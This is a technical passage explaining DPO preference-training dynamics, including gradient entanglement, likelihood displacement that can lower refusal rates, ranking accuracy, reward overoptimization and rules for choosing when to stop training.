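The loss allows the chosen response to lose probability because it depends only on Δ. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain why training often takes this route. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A gradient descent step moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r, so for a small step

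change in log π(y_c|x) ≈ C(‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r)

change in log π(y_r|x) ≈ C(g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²),

where C = ηβ(1 − σ(u)). The dot product g_c·g_r is large when the parameter changes that raise one response also raise the other. It appears in both formulas, so neither log-probability moves independently of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

The table shows three cases, with changes in multiples of C.

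| ‖g_c‖ | ‖g_r‖ | g_c·g_r | Chosen | Rejected | Margin Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 75 | +25 | −150 | +175 |
| 10 | 15 | 120 | −20 | −105 | +85 |
| 15 | 10 | 120 | +105 | +20 | +85 |

The margin grows in every row because its change is C‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative. The chosen response loses probability when the dot product of the two gradients exceeds ‖g_c‖², and the rejected response gains probability when it exceeds ‖g_r‖². Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities fell in a Llama 3 8B run, but both rose overall in a Mistral 7B run. A joint rise matters when training is meant to suppress unsafe responses, because the margin would still grow while those responses became more likely.

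The gradients overlap mainly because the responses share tokens. For example, the responses "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "Negative sentiment based on my judgement" differ only in their first word. At that position, the loss contrasts two words in the same context, so it can raise the probability of one and lower that of the other. At every later position, it pushes the probability of the same word up in one response and down in the other. The contexts differ only slightly, so these pushes largely cancel, and the stronger one determines whether the word's probability rises or falls in both responses. Under the assumptions of Yuan and colleagues, the downward push is stronger, and a longer shared ending lowers the probability of the chosen response more.

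Yuan and colleagues tested this explanation by training GPT-2 small on sentiment labels of different lengths. The chosen response gained probability when the label was a single word. It lost probability when both responses shared a short ending, and lost more when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some shared words were almost parallel. The order of the results supports the explanation, but the formula didn't predict the drops in the runs with shared endings, where the measured dot products were too small. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

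### Where the probability goes

When the chosen and rejected responses lose probability overall, that probability has to go to other responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that much of it goes to whatever was already most likely under the model, which they call the squeezing effect.

The effect comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for the next token (logits) into probabilities. A gradient step that pushes down token R lowers R's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The likeliest token gets the largest boost. With a step size of 1:

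| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.958 |
| B | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.018 |
| R | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

R's probability was already almost zero, so A's gain of nearly 0.06 came mostly from B and C. If B were the first word of a good answer, that answer would have become less than half as likely. The effect is stronger when R is already improbable, as it often is in datasets written by people or other models. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason DPO works better on responses sampled from the policy itself.

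If the chosen and rejected tokens appeared in the same context, the upward push on the chosen token would exactly cancel the squeezing. But after the first token where the two responses differ, their contexts also differ, so the upward pushes on the chosen response no longer exactly cancel the downward pushes on the rejected one.

To measure the effect, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probability of other responses to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. Nearly all the responses they tracked became less likely during DPO. They also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs.

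The chosen and rejected curves can both move the right way while an answer outside the preference data also gains probability. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They trained on five correct answers as chosen and five wrong ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely answer. The chosen answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted answer also gained probability, although no preference label supported it.

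### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, each run used one prompt and one-token responses. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO. They did ten runs for each combination, each with a different prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten runs.

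| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |

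The first row has the largest fall, but it is harmless because the model still agrees. In the other rows, the two responses had similar meanings, and tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. The experiment rules out several earlier explanations, such as conflicts between training examples or between the tokens of a long response. The same thing happened without the initial fine-tuning. It also happened with IPO, so a loss with a finite target margin doesn't prevent it.

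Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen response gains probability when both responses are single tokens, but they keep the model's internal representation of the prompt (the hidden state) fixed and train only the final layer. These results differ because Razin and colleagues let the hidden state change too, which makes the positions of the tokens in the model's embedding space matter.

For example, if Never, No and Yes sit at −2, −1 and +1 on a line, and shifting the hidden state changes each token's logit by its position times the shift, then favouring No over Never requires a positive shift, which favours Yes even more. If No starts at 0.90 and the other two at 0.05 each, a shift of 2 lowers No to 0.25 and Never to 0.002, while Yes rises to 0.75. The margin Δ grows by only 2. This example also contradicts a corollary by Jian and colleagues that DPO never narrows the gap between the two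 probabilities. The gap between No and Never shrinks here from 0.85 to 0.25, although the corollary does hold for log-probabilities.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Add up the hidden states over all the tokens of the chosen response to get H_c, and do the same for the rejected response to get H_r. The score is

H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖².

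The score has the same form as the condition for entanglement, with hidden states in place of gradients, but it takes only one pass through the model per response. Researchers ran DPO on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score. The chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subset. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the losses.

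### When refusal training reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, they sampled two responses from each model and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose between them. The models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs were two refusals.

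On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The loss improved throughout training. Pushing down the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of similar refusals, including the chosen one, and some of that probability moved to harmful answers.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores reversed the result and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again above that. Training on all the pairs with an added supervised term, which directly rewards raising the chosen response's probability, prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. When the pairs instead used human-labelled responses from a range of other models, the chosen responses gained probability and refusals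 didn't fall. This supports the view that the similarity of the pairs caused the damage, since the task and the loss were the same.

Most DPO runs don't go this badly. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless for that kind of training. A dataset made mostly of near-duplicate refusals is an extreme case, but developers can easily create one by sampling pairs from a model that already behaves well.

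### Remedies

Several methods add a term to the loss for the chosen response alone. DPOP subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In the opening example, the chosen response's log-probability is 10 below its starting point. In Yuan and colleagues' formula, a penalty of 0.5 per unit lowers the sigmoid's input from 4 to −1, which raises the pair weight from 0.018 to 0.73. The loss also depends more on the chosen response than on the rejected one. When Yuan and colleagues compared nine losses, those with an explicit term for the chosen response, such as DPOP, raised its log-probability, while DPO lowered it.

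Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, propose a loss called MIO. If ρ_c and ρ_r are the policy's probabilities of the two responses divided by the reference model's, the loss is

log(1 + 1/ρ_c) + ½ log(1 + ρ_c) + ½ log(1 + ρ_r).

Setting the derivative with respect to ρ_c to zero gives ρ_c = 2, so the loss is lowest when the chosen response is twice as likely as under the reference model. If the chosen response falls far below that, the upward push on its probability stays close to full strength, even after the rejected response has become very unlikely. Lv and colleagues report that MIO reduces the fall in the chosen responses' probability late in training and matches or beats other methods on reasoning and mathematics tests.

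Other remedies act on the gradients. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each of the two gradients by its norm. In the second row of the entanglement table, the chosen response would then gain 2 instead of losing 20, and to a first approximation it could never fall. Jian and colleagues combine DPO with supervised fine-tuning and penalise the model when the rejected gradient is larger than the chosen one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss has high curvature and uses an optimiser that avoids them. Gate-DPO weakens the gradient on rejected responses that are already unlikely.

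Ren and Sutherland instead change the starting model. They run supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. When ChatGPT judged the resulting model against the usual one, it won only 47% of comparisons before DPO but 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the latter figure was 60%.

Two newer proposals change the objective. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance.

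It isn't clear which remedy is best. Filtering worked better than a supervised term in the refusal experiment, but *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method keeps those pairs and trains with a curriculum, and it beat both DPOP and DPO with a supervised term on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants significantly outperformed the original. It makes sense to check for harmful displacement before adopting a remedy.

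A steady probability for the chosen response doesn't rule out problems. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* combined DPO with a supervised term, and the chosen reward stayed between −0.07 and 0.05 while the rejected reward fell to −14.2. Almost the whole margin came from making the rejected responses less likely, which is consistent with squeezing.

### A positive margin can hide a wrong ranking

The logged margin has a second limitation because it measures only change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100. After training, the policy gives them −118 and −108. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 8, so Δ = 10 and, at β = 0.1, u = 1. The pair counts as correct in the logged accuracy, but the policy is still about 22,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen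 one.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once Δ reaches c. The researchers prove that this happens exactly when the pair's loss is at most −log σ(βc).

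| c | Loss needed at β = 0.1 | Training needed (ct in the growth law) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.313 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 58 |
| 60 | 0.0025 | 408 |

The larger the reference model's error on a pair, the more the pair's weight shrinks before its ranking changes. In experiments with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, DPO rarely reversed a ranking. When Pythia's validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

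Published models have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues compared each model's ranking accuracy on the AlpacaFarm validation set with an ideal accuracy, which they computed by assuming that training had reached its optimum on the true preferences.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal (median over β) | Per-token ranking accuracy | Ideal per token (median over β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
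| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Length explains part of the low scores. A longer response has a lower total log-probability, and judges often prefer the longer one. Dividing by length removes that penalty, but accuracy is still only slightly above chance. The ideal figures are also hard to reach, because the optimal margin is very large wherever the raters were nearly unanimous. A policy that reached those margins would have moved far from the reference model.

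Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They scored Pythia's answers with a GPT-4 judge during training and found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the model had moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### How the reference model changes the push

Cho describes which pairs a hinge version of DPO learns from, depending on whether the reference model and the policy rank them correctly. The table adds the weight each pair gets in the standard loss when β = 0.1 and the log-probability gap between the two responses is 20 under the reference model and 10 under the policy.

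| Reference model | Policy | Hinge version | u | Standard pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | no learning | 1 | 0.27 |
| wrong | right | no learning | 3 | 0.05 |
| right | wrong | learning | −3 | 0.95 |
| right | right | learning | −1 | 0.73 |

The standard loss never gives a pair zero weight, so Cho's table exaggerates the effect. Still, the pair that both models rank correctly has nearly three times the weight of the pair that both rank wrongly, because the policy's margin for the preferred response is lower than the reference model's on the first pair and higher on the second. Without the reference model in the loss, the hinge version would learn from exactly the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

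Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this reliance on the reference model breaks the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. They describe an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference model but still favour the rejected response. The policy in the worked example above, with Δ = 10 and c = 20, falls in this space. According to the paper, DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the true reward difference exceeds βc for every pair, which here means exceeding 2.

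That condition determines whether the optimal RLHF policy favours the chosen response, but the derivation of DPO doesn't require the policy to do so. If 80% of judges prefer the chosen response, the true reward difference is 1.39 and the best Δ is 13.9 for both methods. With c = 20, both optimal policies still leave the rejected response ahead by 6.1. Yang and colleagues note that for RLHF this is the right trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Their warning that policies can become trapped is too strong. The weight on a pair starts at 0.5 whatever the reference model's ranking, and with c = 20 it is still 0.12 when the ranking reverses. At c = 60 it would be 0.0025, so progress could be too slow to matter in a normal run. Their remedy adds a constraint that favours the chosen response in absolute terms, which is useful if a developer wants that ranking even if the policy moves further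 from the reference model.

### From a pattern to the next check

The usual logs are much more informative if they also include the chosen and rejected log-ratios without β, the ranking accuracy, and the log-probability of the most likely tokens along the chosen responses. It is best to measure these on a fixed set of held-out pairs and to sample a few dozen answers at each checkpoint.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
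|---|---|---|
| Margin grows, chosen and rejected both fall | overlapping gradients or squeezing | read sampled answers; compute CHES scores |
| Margin grows, chosen and rejected both rise | overlapping gradients, with the chosen one larger | count unwanted responses in samples |
| Chosen steady, rejected falls very far | nearly all the margin comes from the rejected response | see whether the likeliest tokens are gaining; look for repetition |
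| Mean margin high, loss also high | a minority of pairs with large negative margins | plot a histogram of u; inspect those pairs for wrong labels |
| Logged accuracy high, ranking accuracy low | the reference model favours the rejected responses, or the chosen ones are longer | compare rankings per token; plot c for each pair |
| Loss stays near 0.693 | very low β, too low a learning rate, or conflicting labels | divide the margin by β to see whether Δ is growing |
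| Loss below −log σ(mean margin) | a scaling error, or averages over different pairs | recompute both from the same log-probabilities |

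## Deciding when to stop

For a pair with one label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, whether or not the model's answers are still improving. The developer therefore has to use some other measure to decide when to stop. Stopping only once the loss flattens is often too late. In the TGDPO experiments, for example, the model trained to convergence with DPO lost its whole gain on AlpacaEval 2.

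### Quality within one pass through the data

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how quality changes during a single pass over the training data. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. They saved four checkpoints during each run of 92,000 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

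For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the weakest regularisation, most models performed best after about a quarter of the data and then declined. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and began to decline almost immediately. The largest model declined little or not at all with IPO. IPO also moved the policy less at a given β, so part of its advantage may come from the choice of β, as the trade-off curves of Tang and colleagues would suggest.

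The timing of the peak is approximate because the checkpoints were far apart and a win rate on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The learning rate also warmed up over the first 150 of roughly 720 steps, so the policy had trained at the full rate for only about 30 steps by the quarter mark.

To summarise the results, the researchers fitted a curve from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who had studied the same problem in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve is

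R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where R stands for quality and a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). R returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far, or 7.4 times the KL. If a/b = 3, for example, quality peaks at a KL of 55 and the gain is gone at about 400.

This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve did. The data are therefore stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for this particular formula. The formula is also hard to use for deciding when to stop, because fitting it reliably takes checkpoints from both before and after the peak.

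Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs with a positive margin was strongly related to the win rate. A length penalty didn't prevent the decline either, so longer summaries weren't its only cause.

### Longer runs, harmful and harmless

The same rise and fall appeared in later experiments with newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on summaries for two epochs, using a reward model in place of human judges. At β = 0.01, most methods peaked after 30–40% of the data.

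The peak can also come much later. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs, then dropped significantly. *WPO* (2024) reports a sharp decline after two epochs. In *RainbowPO* (2024), which uses a related loss, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 46.4% after one epoch to 50.9% after two, peaked after three, and fell slightly after four.

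Some studies found no harm from long training:

- *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) trained a model to avoid a topic when told to. Its success rate rose from 65.6% to 80.2% after one epoch, 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three.
- *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter models to forecast events. Their accuracy levelled off only at the fourth and fifth epochs.
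- *LLMAdBench* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict people's preferences between responses containing advertising. Held-out accuracy rose from 40.3% before DPO to 47.9%, and the final comparisons used the checkpoint from epoch 5.

Each of these studies measured one narrow ability, so damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed. The researchers in the first study chose a single epoch anyway, to keep the model useful for other conversations. They also suspected that their high β of 0.5 had limited the effect of further training.

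Different abilities can peak at different times in the same run. *POET* (2025) used DPO to train models that rewrite prompts for image generators. After about one pass through the data, image quality and aesthetics began to decline, while the match between image and prompt kept improving. *Olmo 3* likewise found that the best amount of preference training depends on the task.

### Why quality peaks early

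Each preference pair constrains only the difference between two responses, and the pairs cover a tiny share of the possible responses. They leave the policy's behaviour on the rest largely undetermined, so a policy can minimise the loss while mostly writing responses that nobody judged.

Early in training, the policy can raise many margins at once by learning what the chosen responses have in common, which probably improves its own responses. Later, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the same margins, but this adds no information about the responses it will write. It may also exaggerate simple features, such as length. Rafailov and colleagues found that, in summaries written by the trained models, length explained more of the implicit reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones.

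They also tested the explanation in a small artificial problem with three choices at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible sequences. They trained a recurrent network on three example sequences, then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as one would expect if many policies minimise the loss.

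Nguyen and colleagues add that the Δ² penalty implicit in these losses stops acting like a KL penalty as the policy moves away from the reference model. In a problem with four possible responses, the gradients of the two penalties pointed in similar directions when β was large but could oppose each other when β was small.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another explanation, which accompanies TR-DPO, a method that updates the reference model during training. As margins grow, the curvature of the loss approaches zero, falling from 0.25 at the start to 0.018 at u = 4, so the loss does little to hold the policy at any particular margin. This is compatible with the coverage explanation, since flat directions matter most when the data don't determine where the policy should go.

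### Objectives with guarantees

Several researchers have tried to change the objective so that its optimum is safe to reach. Their guarantees compare the trained policy with some other policy π*, and depend on how well the data cover the responses π* would write. For one prompt, the coverage coefficient is

C* = Σ_y π*(y)²/π_data(y),

where π_data is the distribution of responses in the dataset. If π* always writes a response that makes up 10% of the data, C* is 10.

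DPO's guarantee depends on the largest such coefficient over all policies. That coefficient is at least 1,000 if a possible response makes up only 0.1% of the data, and infinite if a possible response never appears. Pessimistic methods avoid this dependence by giving less credit to responses whose quality is uncertain. Their guarantees depend only on C*, so the trained policy should do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

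Barla and colleagues compare three pessimistic methods. χ²PO adds a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The χ² penalty grows with the probability ratio itself, so a response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 1,000 to the average, compared with 6.9 for the KL penalty. DPO+SFT adds a supervised term to the DPO loss. The third method is their own, PEPO:

1. Split the pairs into L separate parts and train a small adapter on each, using the same base model.
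2. Add a positive constant λ to u inside the sigmoid, so that each pair saturates at a slightly smaller margin. This is the reverse of SimPO's offset.
3. When generating text, score each response by the lowest probability any adapter gives it, after a correction that puts the adapters on a common scale. Then rescale the scores to sum to one.

Suppose three adapters give a well-covered response probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and an unseen response 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01. Ignoring the correction, the covered response's lowest probability is 30 times the unseen response's, whereas its average is only about 3 times as high. Using the lowest probability works if the adapters make different mistakes. It may work less well against squeezing, which would tend to favour the same likely tokens in every adapter.

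| Method | Assumption about the data | Policies covered | How the error bound scales with N pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ²PO | the reference model wrote the responses | general | √(C*/N) if C* is known, otherwise C*/√N |
| DPO+SFT | the data cover a known base policy well | general, but convex | C*²/√N |
| PEPO | the source can be unknown | a separate parameter for every response | √(C*/N) |

The table leaves out factors for the size of the problem and the range of rewards. PEPO's full theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true and that rewards lie between 0 and R_max. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall relative to π* is then at most of the order of

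√(C* e^(R_max) |X||A|² log(1/δ) / N),

where |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible responses. With about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, the bound is far too large to say anything about text. The theorem also requires L to be at least 3.5 log(|X||A|²/δ), which comes to about 7,600 adapters for a single prompt at δ = 0.05. The experiments used two to four. The theorem's formula for λ also gives an infinite value when all the labels for a pair agree, as they must with one label. In the experiments, Barla and colleagues used a constant of 0.1 for simplicity, because they regard taking the lowest probability across the adapters as the main source of pessimism.

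PEPO did better in the language experiments than the theorem's limited scope would suggest. With enough adapters, its win rate rose and then levelled off instead of dropping. At each method's best epoch, PEPO beat the starting Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% for χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, which violates the assumptions behind χ²PO and DPO+SFT. However, each result comes from one training seed, and PEPO must run all its adapters whenever it generates text.

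Nguyen and colleagues instead multiply each pair's loss by the two responses' probability ratios, π/π_ref, up to a cap. A pair whose chosen response has gained 2 in log-probability and whose rejected response has lost 18 gets a weight of e^(−16), or about one ten-millionth. Pairs therefore effectively stop contributing to training as their responses become unlikely, which acts as automatic early stopping. At low β, the policy stopped moving at a KL of about 30. The paper's formula sets a minimum weight where its text describes a maximum, so anyone implementing the method should follow the text.

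### What each stopping rule needs

With the standard loss, the developer needs a rule for choosing a checkpoint.

| Rule | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of epochs | nothing | the best number changes with the data and settings |
| KL budget | responses sampled from the policy, and a budget from earlier runs | the same KL can go with different quality |
| Target for the mean margin | log-probabilities on held-out pairs | doesn't show which response moved or what the policy writes |
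| Held-out preference accuracy | labelled held-out pairs | has little relation to the quality of the answers |
| Win rate under a judge model | new answers and a judge at every checkpoint | noise, the judge's biases and damage outside the test |
| Floor on the chosen log-probability | log-probabilities on held-out pairs | can stop useful training, or miss damage elsewhere |

One epoch is a common default. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used it for seven of eight open models. But even one epoch can be too many. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* built preference pairs for sonnet writing in three ways, and the best checkpoints came at epochs 2, 4 and 0. With the third set, which had 325 pairs but only 65 prompts, the model was best before DPO began.

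A KL budget measures how far the policy has moved more directly, but it doesn't transfer well. The decline starts at different KL values for different model sizes and losses, and the KL of a whole response also grows with its length. A target for the mean margin has the same problem, and it should at least be set in terms of Δ, since the logged margin includes β.

Preference accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop, because it had little relation to the win rate in the experiments on summaries. Waiting for ranking accuracy to rise could mean stopping too late, because Chen and colleagues found that DPO doesn't improve it substantially until training is far past the lowest validation loss.

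The evidence for using the chosen log-probability to decide when to stop is mixed. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations and found that a positive chosen reward was a better guide to the best checkpoint than the margin or accuracy. But for summaries, Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate first improved as the chosen responses became less likely. If the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is roughly minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Requiring it to stay at or above zero would then prevent any training. A floor makes more sense for tool calls, where few responses are correct. It also makes more sense as a warning of harmful likelihood displacement.

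*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and Locatelli, 2024) also found that a slightly lower likelihood tends to help. It suggests watching the model's k most likely next tokens instead. Performance is likely to decline when probability becomes more concentrated among these tokens (lower entropy) or when their combined probability falls.

A judge's win rate comes closest to measuring what most developers want. Measuring it at a few checkpoints is practical, since Barla and colleagues report that generating and judging answers for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours for an epoch of training. They nevertheless reject early stopping because they consider it impossible to monitor win rates during training. They are right that validation loss is a poor substitute, since stopping at its minimum selected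 a worse checkpoint.

The choice of judge may matter less than expected. Mahadik and colleagues found that two judge models ranked nine settings very similarly for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but the correlation was −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Judges can also share biases, and accuracy is a better test when a task has checkable answers. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, saved a DPO checkpoint every 50 steps and chose among them by accuracy on a development set.

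### An invented run

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rules can conflict. A developer trains with β = 0.1 for two epochs. At each checkpoint, a judge compares the policy's answers to 500 prompts with those of the starting model.

| Epochs | Mean Δ | Chosen log-ratio | KL per response | Preference accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | −2 | 7 | 65% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 10 | −6 | 16 | 69% | 62% |
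| 0.75 | 13 | −10 | 27 | 71% | 61% |
| 1 | 16 | −15 | 39 | 72% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 20 | −22 | 58 | 73% | 53% |
| 2 | 23 | −27 | 71 | 74% | 49% |

Different stopping rules lead to different checkpoints. With a floor of −5 on the chosen log-ratio, training stops at 0.25 epochs, and with win rate as the criterion, it stops at 0.5. A KL budget of 30 allows training up to 0.75 epochs. The one-epoch rule stops training at 1, and a target of Δ = 20 stops it at 1.5. Preference accuracy is highest at 2 epochs, where the policy is no better than the starting model.

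The developer should begin with the win rate, but a win rate near 60% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The checkpoints at 0.5 and 0.75 are therefore indistinguishable, and even the one at 1 may not be worse. The drop by the checkpoint at 1.5 is too large to be noise. The developer can then compare the first four checkpoints on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores probably overstates that checkpoint's true win rate. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

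The developer should also test abilities that the judge doesn't measure and read some of the answers, especially since the chosen responses have become less likely. If the checkpoints at 0.5 and 0.75 still look equally good, the one at 0.5 is the safer choice because it has the lower KL. In later runs with the same model and similar data, the developer can use a KL between 16 and 27 as the signal to start checking more often.

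Keeping a checkpoint saved halfway through the first epoch is better than retraining for half an epoch. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over two epochs, the total learning rate applied up to that checkpoint equals 0.44 epochs at the initial rate. A new run whose learning rate reaches zero after half an epoch would total only 0.25, so it would probably stop well short of the chosen checkpoint.
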